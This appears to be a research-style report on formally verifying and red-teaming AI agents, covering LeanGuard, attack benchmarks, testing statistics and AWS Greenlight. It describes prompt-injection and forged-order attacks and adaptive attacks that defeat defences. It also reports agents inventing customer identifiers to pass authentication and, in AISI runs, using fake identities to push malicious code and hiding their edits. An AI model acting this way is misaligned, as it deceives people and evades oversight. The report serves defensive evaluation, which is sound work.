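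> allow(*c*) ⇔ some permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no prohibition holds ∧ no check ends in an error

Only the rules that apply to *c* count. The last condition causes a refusal when data is missing. Without it, a rule such as "the order is not under dispute" might pass just because the order record failed to load. Rules can also refer to the past through three operators: PREVIOUS (true at the last relevant event), ONCE (true at some earlier event) and SINCE (true ever since some earlier event).

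Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of these rules separately, in a Lean library for temporal logic. They then prove that the program's decision agrees with that definition for every policy and every history. This proof rules out errors in how the program evaluates a policy, but it doesn't show that a given policy prevents a particular harm. An operator who wants to know whether dozens of rules together rule out a double refund still needs a search or a further proof. For the DTap policy, Sankar and colleagues also prove that every admitted call uses a tool with a reviewed description and has a valid grant for each of its effects, and that sensitive calls also carry an unused confirmation.

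In one LeanGuard example, a shop's agent handling an exchange reads a planted note with an instruction to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. LeanGuard refuses the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on her account. The note can't supply either fact, since LeanGuard takes its evidence from the shop's database and its own log.

The main trial used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and telecom companies, each with a written policy. The researchers turned the parts of these policies that tool checks can enforce into 45 rules for 43 tools. Five versions of the language model Qwen attempted 278 tasks each. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the formal rules and changed records, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, they made none. LeanGuard is designed to run only calls that pass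 the rules, so this result mainly confirms that the software works.

Sankar and colleagues also used the largest Qwen version to judge whether runs broke the original written policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% when LeanGuard was running and explained its refusals. Some of the remaining cases involved requirements missing from the formal rules, such as not transferring customers to human staff too early. In others the judge was wrong, for example when it flagged a roaming activation even though the records showed the customer was abroad. The judge was also one of the five language models tested, so these percentages are approximate.

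### Replacing the language model

Both proofs still hold if the language model is replaced, as does the result of a bounded search. An attack success rate doesn't carry over to the new model. The LeanGuard trials, in which a direct attack puts the malicious request in the user's own message, illustrate the difference.

| Language model | Direct attacks that succeeded, unguarded | Direct attacks that succeeded, with LeanGuard | Runs with executed rule-breaking calls, unguarded | The same, with LeanGuard |
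|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.7% | 3.3% | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 53.1% | 3.4% | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6% | 7.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.4% | 11.0% | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.3% | 3.7% | 3 | 0 |

The attack figures come from DTap and the counts of runs from τ²-bench. For the first four language models, attacks succeeded more often as size increased. The fifth, from a later release, didn't follow this pattern, so tests on the first four would have predicted its results poorly. A sixth model would need new attack tests, but the last column would stay at zero as long as the tools, the policy and the enforcement software stayed the same.

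The attacks that got past LeanGuard show that a proof about permissions does not rule out harm through text. Including prompt injections, 289 attacks succeeded. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed a record in any of them, and no call at all in 158. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a misstated bill or a false reason for requesting card details.

A more capable language model may be better at finding harmful sequences of actions that the policy permits. The proof would remain valid, so checking it again would not reveal the problem.

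### Safe because nothing happens

A policy that refuses every call satisfies every claim in the first table, but a proof of this is vacuous. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which examines checks on agents' actions in general, therefore scores a check on two scales: how many correct actions it admits, and how many of the admitted actions avoid silent failure. A stricter threshold usually raises the second score but lowers the first. The operator sets a minimum for safety and chooses the most useful threshold that meets it.

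To check whether a permission policy allows a desired outcome, such as the passenger's refund, engineers can run a second search on the same formal model, replacing the violation in the formula with that outcome. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns a trace in which the passenger receives her refund. If it is unsatisfiable, the policy makes a refund impossible within *k* calls. Each kind of work needs its own search, since a policy might permit refunds but block rebookings. A similar search can test whether a property ever applies. In the faulty document specification above, a search for a trace that adds an entry to the list of tool calls would find none.

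These searches show only that some sequence of calls completes the work. Whether the language model finds that sequence has to be tested, and the measured drop in task completion varies widely.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The checks stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. GPT-OSS-20B recovered from 21% of blocked actions in simpler tasks, but recovery was close to zero in complex retail tasks. In many of the tasks they completed unsafely, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding rests on this single study and needs independent replication.

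LeanGuard had a much smaller effect on τ²-bench. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without it. When they were told only that a refused call had not run, they completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. When they were also told which rule the call broke and given a hint, they completed 70.9%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The explanations raised the share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Success fell 7.9 percentage points on retail tasks but rose slightly in the other two areas. Sah's figures count only safe completions, while these count all completions, but no task completed under LeanGuard included a call that broke its formal rules. A severe loss in task completion therefore looks avoidable in at least some settings.

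On DTap, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read but not to write. Direct attack success fell from 57.9% without LeanGuard to 5.9% with it, but completion of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In travel, finance and law, neither direct attacks nor legitimate tasks ever succeeded, which is the result that refusing everything would produce. The telecom result is more informative because legitimate tasks there rarely need writes. Direct attack success in telecom fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while completion stayed at about 75%. All these rates exclude runs that the benchmark couldn't score, which were about 10% of those without LeanGuard and 14% of those with it.

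Wu and colleagues also report both attack success and task completion. On tasks adapted from Agent-SafetyBench, attacks spread over several runs succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness and 88.4% to 97.6% of the time against other defences. Without an attack, agents using LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the target tasks.

### Extending proof to effects in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs that cover a system's effects beyond the tool call. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The airline's specification might require that a rebooked passenger has less than a 1% chance of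 missing her connection. Its world model would have to cover delays, airports and passengers who don't read their messages.

The world model can be incomplete, but it has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should overapproximate those effects, which means allowing for more than can actually happen, because a proof that covers the extra possibilities also covers the real ones. Moon and Varshney treat the language model this way when they let it return any action. They lose little by doing so, because the dispatch loop limits what any action can do, but nothing similar limits what passengers and weather do. If the world model lets a passenger do anything, she could miss every flight, and no plan could meet the specification.

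*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research aims and describes them as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience and build a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites early results on parts of the problem.

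The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, identifies two critiques as the most substantive: Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to exclude bugs in the Perseverance rover's landing software, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave 80% of the risk. Despite enormous investment, self-driving cars still have no formal guarantee against crashing.

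Dickson also objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model. One of the proposal's examples is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has around 36 trillion. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such proposals need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

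A conservative machine could avoid full simulation by rejecting every sequence not already known to be harmless. But that would block much useful research, and someone would still have to show that the permitted sequences were harmless.

Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that the proposal doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification may allow a stated probability of harm. The correction is fair, but a proved probability is still only as reliable as the world model behind it. Other proponents expect AI to make proofs and verified software much easier to produce. That would help with software, where engineers already have exact rules to reason from, but it wouldn't supply the missing biological knowledge.

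The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can build overapproximations that are sound and still allow useful work. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls the claim that this is feasible "risible". In another comment on the post, a critic asks how anyone could overapproximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A more sympathetic commenter agrees that most of the plan is immature but thinks the part about securing software is worth keeping. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

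## What red-teaming can show, and how strongly

How far a red-team result extends beyond the attempts that produced it depends on the design of the exercise.

### Setting up an exercise

Suppose the airline wants to know whether passengers can trick its agent into paying refunds they aren't owed. Before the first attempt, the evaluators have to settle six things.

| Choice | Airline example |
|---|---|
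| Target | The agent with its real instructions, tools and enforcement point, connected to a copy of the booking system |
| Attacker's access | The attacker can write to the agent as a passenger and send emails that it will read, but can't change its instructions or software |
| Scenarios | Non-refundable fares, refunds already paid, bookings that belong to someone else |
| Success test | A script searches the payment records for a refund that the fare rules exclude |
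| Number of attempts | 3,000, fixed in advance |
| Attacks | A fixed list, or attacks that the attacker revises after each failure |

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, build test cases that software can run without supervision. Each case has a goal (one specific violation), a starting state (such as a mailbox that contains an email with a password) and a script that checks whether the violation happened. The script uses the recorded tool calls and the final state of the simulated services rather than the agent's own account of what it did. Each case also has a harmless version without the attack. If the agent can't complete even that version, its failure to do damage is weak evidence of safety.

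The attacker's access can matter as much as the attacker's skill. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. At the highest, the attacker knows the language model's internal parameters. At the middle, the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and at the lowest, the attacker sees only the output. Feng and colleagues vary which channels the attacker controls. In their harder setting, the attacker writes the user's messages and alters tool results, and average success rates on four widely used agent frameworks reached 93.9%. A passenger controls only her own messages and perhaps an email, so the airline can't use that figure as a forecast.

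The measured success rate can also change greatly with the definition of a successful attack. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) ran 14,294 trials on 29 language-model services. The agents' stored memory contained a forged order to delete files, and Leong counted how often they obeyed. The rule chosen before the trials counted a deletion only if the call named the protected directory or something inside it, and gave an average rate of 1.21%. A second rule also counted deletions of a parent directory, which destroy the protected one too, and gave 12.9%. Counting every deletion gave 20.2%. The second rule looks closest to what an operator would care about, but Leong chose it after seeing the data, which makes it possible to favor a convenient result. The revised paper therefore reports all three rates and withdraws an earlier version's use of 1.21% alone.

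### What clean trials establish

Suppose the agent fails each trial independently with the same probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, since at any higher rate a clean result would be rarer still:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

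The same formula applies to the agent's later work. If the agent fails each task with probability *p*, it completes *N* tasks without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Garman's warning about 1,000 loops is based on this calculation, since an agent with a 0.1% chance of failing each loop has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing all 1,000 without a failure.

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of 1,000 clean tasks at that rate |
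|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 99% |

After 3,000 clean trials, an airline therefore still can't rule out a failure rate at which the agent would probably fail at least once in its next 1,000 tasks. To bound the rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 clean trials, which would take 208 days if run one after another at one minute each. Software can run many trials at once, but human attackers can't make that many attempts. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 means about one failure a day at the volume in the AWS example, 100,000 booking changes a day.

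A single failure in *n* trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. A team may be tempted to fix the fault, rerun the tests and report only the clean run. But the clean run may be due to chance, since an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% passes all of 3,000 trials about 5% of the time. If the team tests 20 versions, each with this same failure rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

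### Ten failures in 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran agents 122 times on a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. That is a rate of 8.2%. One standard way to put a range around it, the Wilson interval, collects every true rate *p* that would make the observed share unsurprising:

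> |10/122 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/122)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate. The observed share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time. Solving for *p* gives a range from 4.5% to 14.4%.

The range accounts only for chance. AISI chose unusual conditions to see the most the agents could do. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It did not tell them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to wrongly treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

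The pooled rate also hides large differences between the seven language models in the test.

| Language model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

An operator who plans to use one of these language models would learn little from the 8.2% figure, because it depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model.

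The runs weren't independent either. One agent posted public instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. This made failures in later runs more likely. When trials influence or resemble each other, they provide less information than the same number of independent trials, so the true interval is wider than the one the formula gives.

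Leong measured this effect in the deletion trials, where results from the same language model tended to be alike. Accounting for this similarity made the interval around the 1.21% rate 4.5 times wider. Because an interval narrows with the square root of the number of trials, the 14,294 trials gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

### Why an average rate does not bind an attacker

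The rule of three also assumes that future attempts will resemble the tested ones. Write *q*(*a*) for the share of test attempts that used attack *a*, and *f*(*a*) for the chance that this attack succeeds. Testing estimates the average:

> *p* = Σ *q*(*a*) × *f*(*a*)

An attacker doesn't have to draw from *q*. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 always makes the airline's agent pay, and the others never do. The average success rate is 0.01%, and 3,000 randomly chosen attempts have a 74% chance of missing that wording. But an attacker who finds it succeeds every time and can share it with others. Increasing the number of trials from 3,000 to 300,000 wouldn't make the average a better measure of that attacker's chance of success.

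The average is still a reasonable forecast of how often the agent will mishandle requests that nobody designed to deceive it, as long as passengers' requests next month resemble those in the test and the language model and tools stay the same.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in spring 2025 that produced a large record of what attackers do when free to search for weaknesses. Gray Swan AI held the competition on its online platform, with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 language models in 44 simulated deployments. In one deployment, a medical assistant had to avoid revealing one patient's records to another. Automated judges ruled on each attempt, and participants could appeal to human experts. Prizes totaled $171,800.

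In about 1.8 million attempts, participants caused more than 62,000 policy violations. Every language model tested broke its rules in every targeted type of behaviour. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the organisers calculated success per user session, which gave an average rate of 12.7%. Attacks typed directly into the conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in material the agent retrieved. For forbidden actions through tools, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for hidden instructions.

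At a success rate of 5.7%, an attacker who makes 50 independent tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To test this kind of persistence, the organisers tried 4,700 successful attacks from the competition on 19 language models. The models violated their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most did so for nearly all behaviours with ten. High rates are unsurprising because the attacks were selected for having worked before, but the attacks also worked on two language models that had not been in the competition.

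Attacks that beat the more robust language models usually beat the weaker ones too. An operator who uses a second language model to check the first therefore can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail, because the same text may fool both. One reusable template led Gemini 1.5 Flash to break its rules for 58% of the behaviours tested. Greater capability offered little protection. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on standard tests, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack.

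### Attacks that respond to the defence

Participants in the competition could revise an attack after each failure, whereas published tests of defences often use a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some add wording to the prompt, some train the language model on known attacks, some use a separate detector to screen text, and some hide a signal that a successful attack should disturb.

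The researchers attacked each defence with a method they expected to suit it, and set no tight limit on computing power. One such method was a program that proposes texts, scores the responses and builds new texts from the best ones. Success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences. Two defences that reword the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks on a standard benchmark, but more than 95% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against them. For MetaSecAlign, which relies on training, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard did best among the detectors, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

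MELON, another of the twelve, runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as coming from the retrieved text rather than from the user, and raises an alarm. Knowing how MELON works raised attackers' success rate from 76% to 95%.

Human attackers did better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants. In a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, whereas each scenario was beaten by at least one participant. An automated attack's failure is therefore weak evidence that a person would fail too. However, most operators can't repeat a contest of this size for every update.

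These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed from one defence to another. They also don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, but they do refute the original claims of near-zero risk. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that the best an evaluator can hope for is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

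All 12 defences depend on how a language model or a trained detector responds to text. None is a fixed permission policy, so these results don't weaken a solver's proof about such a policy, although an attacker can still attack the proof's assumptions.

Work in 2026 has made clearer how much a measured attack success rate depends on the attacker. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, attacked agents on DTap, the benchmark from the LeanGuard trials. They kept the tasks and language models the same and changed only how their automated attacker divided its work between diagnosing a failed attack and writing the next one. The overall success rate ranged from about 46% to 63%. A report that an agent resists half of all attacks therefore needs to identify the attacker, and a lower attack success rate in next year's report may only mean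 that the evaluators used a weaker one.

### What a test set leaves out

Even without an adversary, a test set can miss whole kinds of failure. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much test sets miss. Their program, SafeAudit, has a language model list sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger and consider where each could go wrong. For example, a look-up might return two matches, or an amount might be out of date by the time the agent pays it. The program then turns each sequence into cases with different users, such as a startup's finance chief running payroll or a charity's treasurer paying out grants. The users mean no harm, though some are in a hurry or tell the agent not to ask questions.

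In one such case, the user asks the agent to reply to an invoice in one email thread and to use the payment link from the same email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a forwarded message in a second thread, and that message may be malicious. Each step looks normal on its own.

Chen and colleagues decide whether a SafeAudit case is new by converting the existing test set into rules. For each existing case, a language model writes a short instruction that would have prevented the failure. The researchers remove duplicates and add the instructions to the agent's prompt one at a time. A SafeAudit case counts as uncovered if the agent still behaves unsafely in it with all the instructions in the prompt.

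The SafeAudit tests used three safety benchmarks, with four environments from each and agents built on three small language models. SafeAudit generated 500 cases per environment. On average about 31% were uncovered, but the share ranged from 5.6% to 78.0% across the 36 combinations of environment and model. Asking a language model for unsafe cases without first listing the tool sequences found fewer in almost every combination.

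These percentages depend on the agent and the judge as well as the test set. The rules are only text in a prompt, and a weak language model may read a relevant rule and still break it. In the health environment of Agent-SafetyBench, one of the three benchmarks, 69.6% of cases were uncovered with GPT-4o-mini and 13.4% with GPT-5. Much of that difference must come from the agents, since the benchmark was the same. The judge is also a language model, and when the researchers switched to a different one, the uncovered share in the email environment fell from 56.4% to 45.8%.

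The uncovered share is also a share of the cases that SafeAudit generated, and nobody knows how many unsafe cases exist. In the two environments that Chen and colleagues examined more closely, the share rose as they added test cases and then levelled off. That could mean that SafeAudit had found most of the unsafe cases, or that it could not generate new kinds of them. A completed bounded search of a formal model doesn't leave this ambiguity. Chen and colleagues say that the space of unsafe interactions is unbounded and that they don't claim to have covered all of it.

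### Tests that never reach the defence

A test can pass without exercising the defence the evaluators meant to check, much as a vacuous proof can hold because the case it covers never arises. An example comes from Leong, who measured how agents respond to forged orders and also tested an external monitor with two checks. The first rejects records without a valid signature before the agent reads them. The second compares each deletion with a token that specifies which directory the agent may delete from.

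In 1,350 trials, no agent removed a file outside its token's scope, but the second check was tested by only 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted directory. By the rule of three, 83 attempts without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3.6%, even if the attempts were independent. The bound would be about 0.2% if all 1,350 trials had tested scope, but 750 of them ended at the first check, before the software had called a language model, and are evidence only about signatures.

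Of the 83 attempts, 34 used symbolic links, which make a file stored elsewhere appear to be inside the permitted directory. A cruder check that compared only the text of the file paths would have allowed these 34 but presumably stopped the other 49, so those 49 can't show that the better check is working. Leong presents the trials as a test of whether deterministic checks work correctly, and says that they don't estimate robustness against adaptive attackers. In another 42 trials, the attack came through a component that held a valid token, and in 31 of them it caused deletions within the token's scope even though both checks worked as designed.

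A faulty success test can have the same effect. The first version of Leong's paper, from August 2026, used a keyword search to check whether an agent had recognised a forged order. The search found recognition in 98.7% of GPT-4.1-mini's responses, but it mostly matched negated phrases, so a response that reported no sign of forgery could be counted as recognising one. Two judges who did not know the original scores found recognition in at most one of 150 responses. Leong withdrew the finding in October.

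Evaluators can guard against both problems by recording which checks each trial reaches. Suppose the airline makes 3,000 attempts to obtain forbidden refunds, and no money moves. If the agent proposed a forbidden refund in only 40 of them, only those 40 tested the enforcement point. The other 2,960 failed because the language model did not propose the refund, and a replacement model could behave differently. The evaluators can also repeat the exercise in a sandbox with the enforcement point switched off. If still no money moves, the attacks were too weak to test it.

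### Finding routes nobody had described

A confirmed failure is much stronger evidence than a clean result. It refutes the claim that the agent never behaves that way, without any assumptions about whether the tests are independent or how attackers choose their attacks. It can also reveal a route to failure that nobody had thought to forbid.

AISI's July runs did this by accident. AISI was comparing two simulated networks and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. One agent instead researched the maintainers of a public open-source project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

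A solver could have found this route only if an engineer had first described its steps. A formal model of the test would probably have included opening a network connection, which AISI permitted, but it would hardly have included persuading a stranger under a false name or leaving accounts on a public website for the next agent to find. In the real system, an agent could take those actions whether or not anyone had listed them.

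Somebody still has to notice such a route. Staff read what the agent had been doing only after AISI's security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself. AISI then used automated scans and expert review to search all 122 runs, and arrived at the count of ten. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

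## How the formal model is drafted and reviewed by the operator

A solver can only use rules written in logic, but most companies keep theirs in refund handbooks, security standards and the habits of experienced staff. Somebody has to translate these rules into logic, and any mistake carries over into every later proof. Greenlight, a service AWS launched on 1 December 2026, automates much of the translation. It is still in preview, and according to ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight*, AWS has not published prices.

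### From a handbook to a blocked call

Suppose the airline's handbook contains the rule "Refunds over $500 need a supervisor's approval". The table shows how this rule moves through Greenlight's process, as Help Net Security and ITWeb describe it, and gives a possible error at each step.

| Step | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | The team selects documents, business data and logs of past tool calls | The team overlooks a memo that lowered the limit to $300 |
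| Draft | A language model proposes rules | It omits the condition that the approval must be for this particular refund |
| Translate | Software turns the rules into logic | "Over $500" becomes "over $5,000" |
| Check | A solver looks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access | The team resolves a conflict the wrong way |
| Preview | The team sees which scenarios and recorded calls the rules would block | No recorded call involves the faulty rule |
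| Approve | The team accepts or rejects the rules | The team approves 200 rules in an afternoon without reading them |
| Deploy | An enforcement point outside the agent applies the rules | The limit covers the refund tool but not the voucher tool, which also pays out money |
| Revise | Software proposes changes based on recent activity | It treats a repeated mistake as normal practice |

Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations until the team allows them, so a forgotten permission is fairly harmless. If no rule allows seat changes, the agent can't change seats, and passengers soon complain. A forgotten condition is more dangerous. If the rule that allows refunds doesn't require a refundable fare, the agent can refund nonrefundable fares, and everything seems to work until someone checks the accounts.

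Some rules can't be translated exactly into a formal model. In an interview with Computertrends, Shawn Bice, the AWS vice-president for AI services, compared Greenlight's rules to those of chess, and gave "never leave passengers stranded" as an example for an airline. Unlike the rules of chess, this one isn't exact, because it doesn't define "stranded". An engineer would have to substitute a precise rule, perhaps that the agent may cancel a booking only if the passenger has another one to the same destination. That rule would allow a replacement flight three weeks later, and would block a cancellation the passenger had asked for. A proof would show that the agent follows the substitute, which doesn't guarantee that it never leaves passengers stranded.

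Departments can also want incompatible things. Suppose the legal team wants the agent to refund every cancelled flight immediately, while the finance team requires approval above $200. A solver can look for a case to which both rules apply:

> flight cancelled ∧ amount > 200

The passenger with the $300 refund satisfies this formula, so the rules conflict. The solver can't determine which department should prevail, and Bice says people must settle such conflicts. It also can't distinguish mistaken overlaps from deliberate ones, because every deliberate exception overlaps with the general rule it modifies.

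Greenlight also infers rules from what agents have done. According to AWS, this catches nuances nobody wrote down, but it can also turn bad habits into policy. If the airline's agents have often refunded non-refundable fares to calm angry passengers, the log supports a rule that allows it. A preview against the same log won't expose the problem, because the rule came from those calls and blocks none of them. The team has to compare the draft with the written fare rules, or with calls a person has judged.

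The logs may also contain text from outsiders, such as customers' emails, so an attacker could try to plant instructions for the language model that drafts the rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises treating an agent's language model as an untrusted actor, and the same caution makes sense for the model that drafts the agent's rules.

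### What AWS claims for Greenlight

According to ITWeb, Garman said in his launch speech that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and that an agent cannot break a "specified rule". AWS claims in its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, that agents using Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". These are vendor claims, and the launch coverage cites no independent test of the service.

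Bice gave a narrower account to Computertrends, saying that a proof covers only the policies and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled. He called Greenlight one tool among several. UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*, which relays a *Fortune* article, also reports that he limited the check to combinations of actions "within a specified model".

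Garman's claim about breaking rules is defensible if "specified rule" means the formal rule, every tool call passes through the enforcement point, and the running software matches the approved formal model. His claim about misinterpretation is much harder to defend because a language model can mistranslate the handbook when it writes the formula, even though the solver applies that formula exactly as written.

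### Cedar and the limits of translation

AWS cites more than a decade of experience with automated reasoning. *Prove It, Part 1* describes one result of that work, a solver-based engine called Zelkova that checks customers' access policies in the AWS cloud. Those policies were already written in a formal language, so Zelkova did not need to translate handbook prose into logic. Its record is therefore good evidence for Greenlight's solving step but very little evidence for its translation step.

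Agents' permissions are usually translated into Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. A Cedar rule permits or forbids requests according to who is asking, which operation they want, what it acts on and any further conditions. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) explains how AWS applies such rules to agents. A call fails unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids it overrides any that permit it. If the legal and finance teams' rules conflicted over the passenger's refund, the refund would therefore be blocked until the teams resolved the conflict.

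A Cedar rule can use only the information in the request. The Cedar add-on for Strands Agents, an agent framework, supplies the user's identity, the tool's name, its arguments and details such as the hour and the number of calls so far. If the request doesn't include earlier refunds on the booking, a rule can't forbid a second one. AWS has since released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

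A year before Greenlight, AWS introduced a service that drafts Cedar policies from plain English. AWS says it compares each draft with the tools' declared inputs and then applies automated reasoning. According to Buliani and colleagues, this checks for policies that would allow everything or deny everything (which would make any safety proof vacuous), and for rules with no effect. Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* describes the consultancy's informal trial of the service. The reviewer asked for order information to be viewable but not changeable, and got one rule permitting look-ups and another forbidding creation and updates. The reviewer found this convenient for a first draft but couldn't tell how much more the service could handle.

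Checks for extreme policies won't catch a small mistranslation, and AWS's own documentation contains one. The example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has two requirements: only the user John may process refunds, and refunds are limited to "$500 or less". But the Cedar rule contains this condition:

> context.input.amount < 500

The rule wrongly blocks a refund of exactly $500, which in this case is a cautious mistake. Test refunds of $300 and $900 would still give the right answers, so only a test at the limit would reveal it. A solver can also miss wrong translations, and Sankar and colleagues cite work on detecting those that don't change its verdict.

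Even a perfect translation would let John pay out $900 as two refunds of $450, since neither written requirement mentions repeated refunds.

### What "up to 99%" measures

An AWS service called Automated Reasoning checks applies similar methods to what a chatbot writes. AWS announced it in December 2024, as AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024) reported, and released it generally the following August. The operator uploads a policy document, and the software extracts variables and rules from it. Buliani and colleagues, who work at AWS, use a mortgage policy as their example. One of its rules is:

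> down payment below 20% → the mortgage is not conventional

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional mortgage. Language models translate the answer into values for the policy's variables. A solver then calculates that the down payment is 8.57%, finds that this contradicts the policy's rule, and marks the answer INVALID. The service doesn't block the answer, so the operator's own software has to handle it.

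The solver is reliable once the translation is right. To catch translation errors, the service produces several translations in parallel and compares them. If they disagree, it returns AMBIGUOUS along with two possible readings. This works well against random errors but less well when the translations share an error. For example, if the variable "down payment" has a vague description, every translation may misread it the same way. Buliani and colleagues call variable descriptions the most important factor in accuracy.

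AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) advertises the service with the figure in its title. Buliani and colleagues explain that AWS ran the service on Carnegie Mellon's conditional QA dataset, and that over 99% of the answers it marked VALID deserved that mark. Statisticians call this measure precision:

> precision = answers correctly marked VALID ÷ all answers marked VALID

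The service can have high precision while approving few of the correct answers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the service marks 300 as VALID, of which 298 are correct. Its precision is 99.3%, but it has approved only about a third of the correct answers. Returning AMBIGUOUS more often can raise precision.

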